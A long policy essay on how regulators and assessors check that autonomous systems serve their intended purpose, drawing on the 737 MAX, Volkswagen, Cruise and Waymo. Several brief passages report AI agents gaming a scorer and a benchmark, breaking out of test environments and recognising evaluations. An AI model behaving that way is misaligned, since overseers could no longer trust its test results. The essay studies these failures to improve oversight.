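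It is hard to test in advance whether a machine will follow a commander's intentions, because the commander forms them for a particular mission, perhaps years after the review. Some parts of those intentions are easy to give to a machine. For example, a drone with a clock and a satellite receiver can stop after 30 minutes or at a river. But if a commander orders an attack on the trucks along a road and refugees then climb onto one of them, the commander would probably want the drone to break off the attack. The drone will do so only if it can recognise refugees and its designers foresaw that they would matter. If it doesn't detect them, it won't refer the decision to the commander either.

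The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not govern a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if a separate drone or missile carries out the attack.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered an update to the January 2023 policy within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The 2023 text remains the policy unless a revision has since replaced it.

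The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's principles and strategy for responsible AI, but compliance is a further problem. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. The sample is small, not all the projects were weapons and some were at an early stage. Still, a purpose set by a department's leaders has little effect if the requirements that engineers build to do not include it.

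### The four side by side

| Framework | Who states the purpose | Main evidence | Where the purpose can be lost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators name what to protect; the provider declares the use | Risk management, documentation, tests against the provider's thresholds | The declared use is narrower than what users want | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
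| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Parliament, with detail from ministers | Simulation, track and road tests of driving behaviour | Good behaviour does not produce safer roads, or principles conflict | Principles in draft |
| UN Regulation 185 | Regulators set the level; the manufacturer turns it into claims | Safety case, audited safety management, credible tests | The manufacturer's claims leave something out | Adopted; probably in force from early 2027 |
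| US Directive 3000.09 | The department sets policy; commanders and operators form intentions for each mission | Realistic tests, two senior reviews | The weapon cannot sense what would change the commander's mind | In force since 2023; revision ordered |

All four rely mainly on open standards. The phrases "reasonably foreseeable", "careful and competent" and "consistent with intentions" are closer to Diver's example of an open standard, "unreasonable risk", than to his example of a precise rule, which refers to a birthday. Such wording protects the purpose from being defeated by a technicality, but leaves developers unsure what to build.

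### Writing the law as a formula

Some researchers want to reduce that uncertainty by writing regulations that a computer can check. A car's software cannot directly apply a phrase like "reasonable care", so if the law stays vague, engineers at each company decide privately what it means, and the public may learn what they chose only after a crash. A published formula would be the same for every manufacturer, and people could criticize it as they did Mobileye's rules. Regulators could also use it to check millions of miles of driving records.

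Some railway requirements can be formalised successfully. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that did this for the European Train Control System. One requirement is that a train must brake after certain faults, and keep braking until it has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the event. Every term in that requirement refers to something the train can sense or control, so formalising it loses little of its meaning.

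Road traffic is less obliging. Mobileye's rules for reasonable care begin with "do not hit someone from behind", which becomes a minimum distance. For two cars at the same speed v, a simplified version is

**d = vρ + v²/2b − v²/2B**

Here ρ is the time the following car takes to react, b is the braking it can reliably achieve, and B is the hardest the car in front might brake. The first term is the distance the following car covers before it reacts. The other two terms give the difference between the cars' stopping distances.

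At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a B of 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 71 metres if b is 4 and about 34 metres if b is 6. The Highway Code's two-second gap would be 60 metres, so a car using the first value is more cautious than the Code and a car using the second is much less cautious, though both obey the same formula. Most of the disagreement about what is "reasonable" therefore becomes disagreement about b, which also has to change when the road is wet. If a regulator published b, people could at least see which value had been chosen.

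Sogokon and colleagues point out that nobody can yet formalise requirements that refer to what a human operator of a certain skill could do. A law that refers to a "careful and competent human driver" sets such a requirement. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, likewise judged it impossible at the time to turn written standards into specifications that a tool could check, and found that most standards hardly dealt with autonomy. Tools have improved since then, but they do not provide the missing definitions.

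Developers could also optimise against machine-readable law. An agent that can try thousands of programs against a test can do the same with a published statute. Companies needed expensive lawyers to find the gap in the definition of a subsidiary, but an automated search might find such gaps more cheaply and without anyone noticing.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

Judging conduct afterwards avoids much of the difficulty of writing rules in advance. A court can decide the case in front of it without listing every possible situation, and people are better at judging a concrete case than at stating a general rule. A company also can't tune its software to a verdict that the court hasn't reached yet.

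In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, propose that the law treat a computer driver as if it owed other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer drives in a way that would be negligent for a person, and somebody is hurt as a result, the manufacturer would be responsible.

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Under ordinary product liability, the pedestrian may have to prove that the car's design was defective. This could mean hiring experts to examine a neural network that even its developers can't fully explain. Under the proposal, the pedestrian would only have to show that the car ran the light and caused the injury, as in a case against a human driver.

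The manufacturer also couldn't excuse the crash by pointing to its fleet's good record. A person who runs a red light cannot use ten years of safe driving as a defence, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer differently. An average can hide a car that is excellent on motorways but reckless near schools. The duty of care would therefore protect each person from careless driving whatever the fleet's overall record, which a statistical target cannot do.

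One drawback is that somebody has to be hurt first. Compensation prevents later injuries only if it is expensive enough to change how companies design their cars, and a rich company might prefer to pay. Courts are slow, different juries may judge the same manoeuvre differently, and knowing that a crash happened can make it look easier to foresee than it was. Comparing the car with a human driver may also set too low a standard. A human driver would not be negligent for hitting a pedestrian in the dark whom no person could have seen, but a car with laser sensors may be able to detect that pedestrian.

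A court may also need to know why an autonomous car acted as it did. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in memory with one that speeds because it calculates that this is the only way to avoid an accident. A judge might excuse the second, but would need a reliable record of why the car sped, which a neural network may not provide.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. A fleet running one program meets ordinary situations, such as following another car, millions of times a day, which strengthens the case for writing precise rules for them. Rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light past a burning lorry, are better left to a standard, because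 nobody could write a rule for each one.

Koopman and Widen's duty could apply to both, since a car that obeyed every formula might still have driven carelessly. It would do much less for autonomous weapons, because civilians whom a weapon injures abroad can seldom sue the US military. Their protection depends almost entirely on what the reviewers asked before the weapon entered use.

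## Who checks, and with what access

The questions an assessor can usefully ask depend on what the developer provides. An assessor who receives the requirements and the test results can check whether the results meet the requirements. But two companies could submit identical packages even though one company's requirements serve their purpose and the other's omit something vital. No assessor could tell from the packages which company has the problem.

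Assessors also bring knowledge that doesn't come from the package. A pilot would immediately reject the bolted reverser because she knows what reversers are for. But assessors have much less of this knowledge about machines that nobody has operated for long.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, find a similar weakness in audits against safety standards. An auditor can check every document that a standard demands, but the argument for why those documents show safety remains implicit. That argument depends on assumptions the standard's writers made, such as that safety functions are fairly simple. That assumption fails for a robot that has to predict where people will walk, and an auditor could check every required document without noticing.

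One of their examples is an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It works only if body heat is detectable through whatever the workers are wearing. Suppose a warehouse robot must stop when its camera detects a worker, and it passes 10,000 tests. To find out that it might hit somebody in an insulated jacket, an assessor would want some of the following:

- The recorded reason for the requirement. If the reason is that the robot must not hit anyone, "when its camera detects a worker" is visibly narrower.
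- The hazard analysis, with the version of the design it covers. An assessor can look for missing hazards only by seeing which ones the developer considered.
- The assumptions. "Body heat is detectable through clothing" invites the question of what people wear in the cold store.
- Access to the people affected. The workers know about the jackets, and probably about habits that no engineer has seen.
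- Tests that the developer has not seen, like the separate qualification data for the runway network.

Unseen tests help only if testers derive the expected result from the reason for the requirement, not from the requirement itself. If a tester sends in a worker in an insulated jacket, the camera detects nobody and the robot drives on, but it still passes when judged against the written requirement.

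### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports their findings.

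They concentrated on MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling rules. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so the company extended MCAS to cover those conditions.

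Boeing had assessed the safety of Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not call for a new assessment.

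The analysis also depended on an assumption about pilots. If MCAS activated by mistake, it would move the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing allowed a pilot one second to recognise the problem and three to react, so the stabiliser would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome. Boeing also judged repeated mistaken activations no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. In the accidents, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. When the FAA (2022) did its own review of the aircraft, the safety issues it listed included these repeated commands and the use of a single sensor to trigger them.

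The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no study to support the figure. The three-second part dates back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for failures they expected. A stricter check of compliance would not have exposed this mistake, because the regulator's own guidance contained it. More tests of the software against Revision E would not have exposed it either, because the error was about how quickly pilots respond.

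The FAA was also badly placed to question any of this. It received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The details, some important assumptions, and the analysis of how failures might combine stayed inside Boeing. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, so the FAA staff who had heard of it could not easily see what it did.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the checking, an arrangement common among aviation authorities. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that too. The reviewers saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees, who were also expected to try to resolve problems internally before taking them to the FAA's experts.

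The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is a judgement made with hindsight, and less certain than their findings about the documents, which they read for themselves. Their recommendations are also those of individual members, not a consensus. Several concern access:

- The FAA should know all the design assumptions and every change to the design, and a late change should lead back to the safety analysis.
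- It should question the applicant's assumptions and demand substantive support for them.
- Applicants should submit their analysis of combined failures.
- Applicants should have a safety team that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design.

The team's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that as systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to address every scenario, so an aircraft may comply with all of them and still not be safe.

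### Cars that recognised the test

Boeing's assessors saw too little of the reasoning. In the diesel emissions scandal, the car behaved differently during tests, so the assessors saw too little of its behaviour.

Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and, in normal driving, let the cars emit nitrogen oxides (NOx) at up to 40 times the American standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, all of which closely matched the official procedure. A fixed procedure is easy to recognise, and software can detect that a car is on rollers in a laboratory simply because nobody is steering.

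In Europe, the problem went well beyond one company. Most diesel cars approved under the Euro 5 and early Euro 6 standards emitted much more NOx on the road than their laboratory limit, as Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues (2020) note in *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*. The European Commission's own researchers had been pointing out this difference since 2012, three years before the scandal. But manufacturers only had to pass the laboratory test, so a car could be approved however much it emitted on the road.

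Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on real roads, with measuring equipment attached to the car. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the Commission's research service, describes how the rule tightened. The laboratory limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. On the road, cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times that limit, or 168 milligrams, partly to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. This multiple later fell to 1.43, then to 1.1, or 88 milligrams, in September 2023.

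The Centre measured 117 cars on the road. Most of the older diesels emitted far more than their limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. All roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their on-road limits when driven within the conditions those rules set. Valverde Morales and colleagues conclude that the road test forced manufacturers to fit effective exhaust-cleaning equipment. Emissions from the newest cars are so low that Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not?*, investigated whether roadside sensors can still measure them reliably.

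This is strong evidence of a real improvement, but it doesn't show how much the road test contributed. Europe introduced a better laboratory test at the same time and soon afterwards strengthened its checks on cars already in use, and manufacturers had good reason to be careful after the scandal. The Centre also belongs to the institution that proposed the rules. The road test itself covers only limited ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car may still emit more outside them.

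The road test worked without anyone having to find Volkswagen's software because it measured exhaust emissions in conditions close to ordinary driving. A car that cleaned its exhaust throughout such a drive met the rule's purpose. Regulators could use an instrument to measure NOx, but no instrument measures whether a car drove like a "careful and competent" person, so people still need to judge the result of an unseen road test of an automated vehicle. AI agents may also recognise tests by subtler signs than a motionless steering wheel, which is one reason the UK's AI Security Institute was cautious about its results for GPT-6 Astra.

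### What assessors may question now

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. For uses such as recruitment, the provider checks its own documents and quality management, then declares that the system complies. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities approve to assess products. Under the Act, they mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products whose safety laws already require a notified body.

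A notified body that assesses a system under the Act's own procedure has fairly good access. It can examine the training and testing data, demand further tests or run its own, and obtain the trained model if other means of checking have failed. The provider must also document the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices, so the notified body can object that the provider has overlooked a foreseeable risk. But the provider defines the intended purpose, and the notified body can't replace it. It could object that the tool for ranking job applicants discriminates, but not that resemblance to earlier recruits is a poor guide to ability. A provider that assesses its own system can question anything, including the intended purpose, but it has the least incentive to do so.

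Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit ordinarily checks compliance, and the obvious standard for an AI company is its own safety policy. An auditor using that standard could find that the company skipped a test its policy requires. But if the policy never mentions agents breaking out of their test environment, the auditor couldn't report that omission as a failure unless the law or the contract also allowed criticism of the policy.

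SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would, as introduced, have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to set safety standards for AI and certify developers that met them. Such an organisation could question a requirement because it would have written it, but it would then be judging its own work. If developers could choose their certifier, they might also prefer a lenient one. AB 1405, another Californian bill from that year, proposed making auditors enrol with the state and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. That could make auditors more honest without widening the range of questions they may ask.

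Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls checks whether they work as the company intends, so this too is a compliance check. The board committee might be better placed to ask whether the controls serve their purpose, since directors have the authority to change them, but directors answer to shareholders.

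Embedded evaluators could see much more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Somebody inside a company can ask the person who wrote a requirement what it was for, while there is still time to change it. Whether these evaluators may do so depends on terms that a pledge alone doesn't settle, especially who pays them, what they may publish and whether anybody has to answer them.

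METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how useful such access is. The investigators could read the agents' records, so they could examine what the agents believed about the scorer as well as which rules they broke.

### Separate reviewers, shared mistakes

Adding more reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. They had 27 people at two universities each write a program from the same specification, and found that the programs failed together much more often than chance would explain.

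In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The program has to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test of 200 cases. They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

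Using different agent software reduced shared failures surprisingly little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent software, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agent software.

Most of the shared failures came from two clauses that involve fitting three points inside a circle. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this mistake would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

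Geometry settles the answer, so that clause is hard but not ambiguous. Two other clauses, about the angle that three points form, were ambiguous. A programmer can measure either the inside or the outside of the angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does under the specification's rule for treating nearly equal numbers as equal. Some programs written with a Gemini model measured a different side from the researchers' reference program, so the researchers counted them as wrong. The paper attributes most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its analysis of the faults supports this only for the smaller group.

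The researchers also combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two in a group could usually outvote. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs shared a mistake. Voting among reviewers likewise doesn't remove mistakes that most of them make.

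The researchers used one specification and generated one program for each combination. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a second replication that covered 224 problems and 12 models. In that replication, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

Ghanem uses a formula to explain why. Let b be the probability that a builder makes an error in a given situation, and t the probability that a checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the probability that an error escapes both is

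**P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)**

E means the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the builder and the checker tend to have trouble with the same situations. Suppose a fifth of situations are hard, and in those the builder errs half the time and the checker misses half the errors, while neither fails elsewhere. Each then has an average failure rate of 10%. If their failures were independent, 1% of situations would end in an undetected error, but the actual rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

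Hiring another company does not necessarily reduce the covariance. Ghanem discusses the engineering standard IEEE 1012, which defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two firms could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model to write and review the code, or different models trained on much the same data. Ghanem therefore wants to measure independence directly. Testers would plant known errors, then compare how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the builder's own errors.

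Human reviewers can lose their independence too, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to adopt its assumptions. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's verdict. This complicates the case for giving assessors the developer's reasoning, because assessors who begin with Boeing's hazard analysis may adopt the assumption that high speed is the critical case. It would be sensible for assessors to write their own list of hazards from the purpose and the design before they read the developer's list and ask about the differences.

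### Only the owner can settle it

Even perfectly independent reviewers could not have resolved the ambiguous angle clauses. They could have pointed out the two readings, but choosing between them requires someone who can decide what the launch program is supposed to do. The experiment had no such person, so the reference program's reading counted as correct.

Ghanem generalises this argument. Every automated checker, whether a language model, a code analyser or a proof tool, compares a system with some stated property. If the property leaves out a case or permits a harm, a check against it cannot reveal the mistake, and only the requirement's owner can rule on it. Ghanem claims only that owners are entitled to decide, not that they are always right. Lahiri reached much the same conclusion about users and their specifications.

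The argument is stronger for settling errors than for finding them. A reviewer of the runway network could notice the missing sideways distance by comparing two parts of the same study, without consulting an owner. Ghanem also cites the coding-agent experiment as evidence, but most of its shared failures were geometry mistakes that could be settled without an owner.

It can also be unclear who owns the purpose. A company that buys a warehouse robot can decide how fast it should work, but not whether hitting an occasional worker is acceptable. That part of the purpose belongs to the public, and a regulator has to answer on the public's behalf. If an assessor may consult only the developer, the assessor will learn what the developer wanted, which may be what needs questioning.

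Regulators could therefore give assessors the right to question a named person with authority over a requirement, and withhold approval until that person answers in writing. This would cause delays, and some of these people would simply confirm the existing text, but it would leave a record of who had decided. On the 737 MAX, an assessor might have asked whether four seconds was long enough for an airline crew who did not know what was about to go wrong. The FAA would have had to answer, since the figure came from its own guidance.

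## Learning from operation that a requirement was wrong

No assessor asked about the four seconds before two crashes revealed the answer. Operation exposes mistakes that designers and assessors miss, because systems meet conditions that nobody chose to test. But people may then correct the wrong thing. For example, a company can repair its software after an accident but keep the requirement that led to the accident.

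### The assurance–revision loop

Krentsel and colleagues place a second loop, which they call the assurance–revision loop, around the one in which an agent revises a program until a check accepts it. The outer loop starts when people reject something the system did, or when other evidence weakens their confidence in the system.

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour and its conditions.
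2. Decide whether the program, the requirements, the assumptions, the check or a safeguard has to change.
3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Build and check the system again.
5. Release it gradually, with limits on who is exposed, conditions for stopping and a tested way of going back.

The second step distinguishes the loop from ordinary bug-fixing.

| Diagnosis | What happened | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
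| Program fault | The program broke a requirement under conditions the assumptions already covered | Fix the program and add a test |
| Requirement gap | The requirements permitted behaviour that the responsible people reject | Revise the requirements and extend the check |
| Model gap | Real conditions differed from the assumptions in a way that mattered | Revise the assumptions, the check or the safeguards, and the program if necessary |

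If the developers of the key-value store had only rewritten the program to keep its users' data, the next agent asked to make it faster would start from the same requirements and predictable benchmark, and could easily find the same trick again.

Krentsel and colleagues build the loop from established practices, such as staged releases and incident reviews, but do not report an experiment on the whole loop. Two robotaxi companies had already gone through a similar process in public.

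### What a monitor can notice

Somebody first has to notice the unwanted behaviour, and runtime monitors like those on the debris-removal arm can help. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes one in a simulated warehouse, where a robot hangs from an overhead gantry and a person works nearby. The monitor checks that the two stay far enough apart, using limits from standards for robots that work alongside people.

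The monitor depends on those limits, and it will report the danger too late if they don't allow for somebody who trips. A monitor also can't report what its requirement leaves out, so one that enforced "reversers only on the ground" would have raised no alarm at Warsaw.

Krentsel and colleagues therefore want monitors for assumptions as well as requirements. A monitor on an airliner could compare wheel speed with speed over the ground and raise an alert whenever the aircraft was moving but its wheels weren't turning. This would expose the false assumption about aquaplaning even on a landing where nobody needed reverse thrust. But someone must first have written the assumption down and decided what should happen after an alert.

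Monitors derived from the same documents as the program can share its omissions, so Krentsel and colleagues also recommend independent measurements. People outside the company can supply some of these, because they judge what a vehicle does without knowing its requirements.

### Cruise: a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour.

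Pulling over was a safety measure because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a collision may block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise explained in its recall report that the right response depended on the collision, and that in some cases the car was supposed to stay where it was.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car and therefore directed the car to pull over. The pedestrian's legs remained visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not keep track of her as a person.

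This was a false belief, like the one that makes the rescue robot leave a survivor under the rubble, and a better collision detector would make such errors less likely. But the rule for choosing a manoeuvre was also incomplete, because it allowed the car to move after a collision without establishing where the person was. A human driver who knew he had hit somebody would be expected to check before driving off, whichever part of the car had struck her. A monitor that checked whether the car pulled over after every side impact would have recorded this as a success.

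Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November and changed it so that the car would remain stationary in a similar crash. The company estimated that, without the change, such a crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall changed how the car responds to the collision, which went further than correcting one wrong classification. But it covered only crashes like this one, and a pedestrian can end up under a car in other ways.

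Regulators also found problems with what Cruise had told them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, judging the vehicles unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, later obtained a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. A regulator who read only the crash reports would have had no reason to question the pull-over manoeuvre, so the first step of the loop had failed.

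### Waymo: giving way to a school bus

The problem with Waymo's cars emerged through many smaller incidents. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, citing media reports of the incident. It had happened in Atlanta, and the news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its own buses' cameras. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a problem, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

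The district, Austin ISD, counted 19 illegal passes, about 1.5 a week. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August and 14 November. In one, the Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a feature meant to help buses caused some of this. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which included school buses. In August 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

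Staying stopped for children and not holding up buses are both reasonable requirements. They conflicted only when the software misjudged the situation, because a car that waits while children board is not normally delaying the bus. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritized clearing the path over staying stopped. The change fixed a fault and also settled which requirement takes priority, but the recall report does not quote the company's requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether those were rewritten too. The report's field for the cause is blank, although its description of the defect mostly explains it.

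That explanation doesn't cover every pass. Waymo dates the first known event from this behaviour to 22 September and links it to 12 citations. Austin's videos began in August and showed 19 passes, so at least seven passes either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault.

### After the software change

Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five passes are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because all of them had happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software.

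Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the installation was complete. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three further violations after that session, and 24 in total by mid-January. There were five more violations in two months, compared with 19 in the previous three, which suggests that the rate fell by more than half, though the later period included the winter holidays.

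A pass on 12 January had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

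Changing the priority between two rules could not have prevented this. The car stopped, detected its uncertainty and sent a query to a person, as a cautious designer would want. The design assumed that the person would answer correctly. One fix would be to keep the car waiting whenever its sensors still detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant says. But if the sensors have misidentified a roadside sign as a stop arm, the car may then be stuck, which is the kind of problem remote assistants are there to solve.

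In March, the board had not yet determined a probable cause. Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the board can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

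Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The period after the remedy was much longer than the period before, so most incidents could have happened after it even if they had become rarer. Calculating a rate would require the number of incidents and the number of buses encountered, but NHTSA's filing keeps the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo's reply counts only citations, although its first known incident led to none. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

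Human drivers also break this rule, and Austin's cameras still record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Travis Pickford, of the district's police, as saying that ticketed drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket can change how one driver behaves, but it changes nothing in a robotaxi until engineers revise the software. The revision can then change every car in the fleet within days, which increases both the benefit of a correct diagnosis and the harm from a wrong one.

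### Reports of behaviour that injured nobody

A federal order from 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. This process can be quick. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA began an investigation the following day (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

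But the order applies only when there is a crash, and none occurred when Waymo's vehicles passed stopped school buses. Waymo's monitoring detected the 22 September event more than three weeks before news coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation. A framework could require companies to report near misses, including any pass of a stopped school bus.

Some unwanted behaviour may not break any rule. In December 2025, Waymo's cars froze during a power failure in San Francisco and blocked other traffic, because their software could not handle the traffic lights being out. Stopping in an uncertain situation is sensible for one car, but much less so for many cars at once. A list of reportable violations might not include this, so the reporting duty would also have to cover behaviour that the affected people reject.

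Such a reporting duty needs limits. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, and a regulator would learn little from a report on each encounter. Companies could instead report when a complaint from a school or the police proves justified, when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer that the car acts on, or when engineers withdraw an update because of how the cars behaved. These triggers are suggestions based on the two cases, and nobody has tested them as a set.

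The Cruise penalty shows that a regulator also needs some evidence the company didn't select. Austin's bus cameras happened to provide such evidence. Regulators could arrange for it by requiring companies to preserve the original sensor records and by giving schools, police and other road users a way to submit their own.

### Revising the requirement and checking again

American recall law already requires manufacturers to describe a safety defect and its remedy. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo had installed the fix on every affected car a week earlier, and its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The filing therefore changed no software, but it produced a public explanation of the conflict between two features, which other developers can read.

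A stronger duty would require the company to state the old requirement, the new one, and which assumption proved false. Assessors could then look for mistakes in the new requirement. For example, Waymo's remedy puts staying stopped for a school bus above clearing the path for other vehicles. An assessor might ask what the car should do when an ambulance comes up behind it while children are still crossing. The new priority seems right in that case, but it may be wrong once the children are safely on the pavement and the bus driver has forgotten to retract the stop arm.

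Re-assessment should also follow changes that seem unrelated to the requirement. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, until engineers changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Boeing similarly extended MCAS to low speeds without revisiting the safety analysis. Krentsel and colleagues recommend an assurance argument that lists the conditions under which it stops being valid. If Waymo's argument for safety around buses had listed "the software can no longer tell whether a bus is waiting or trying to leave", changing the prediction method would have triggered a new check.

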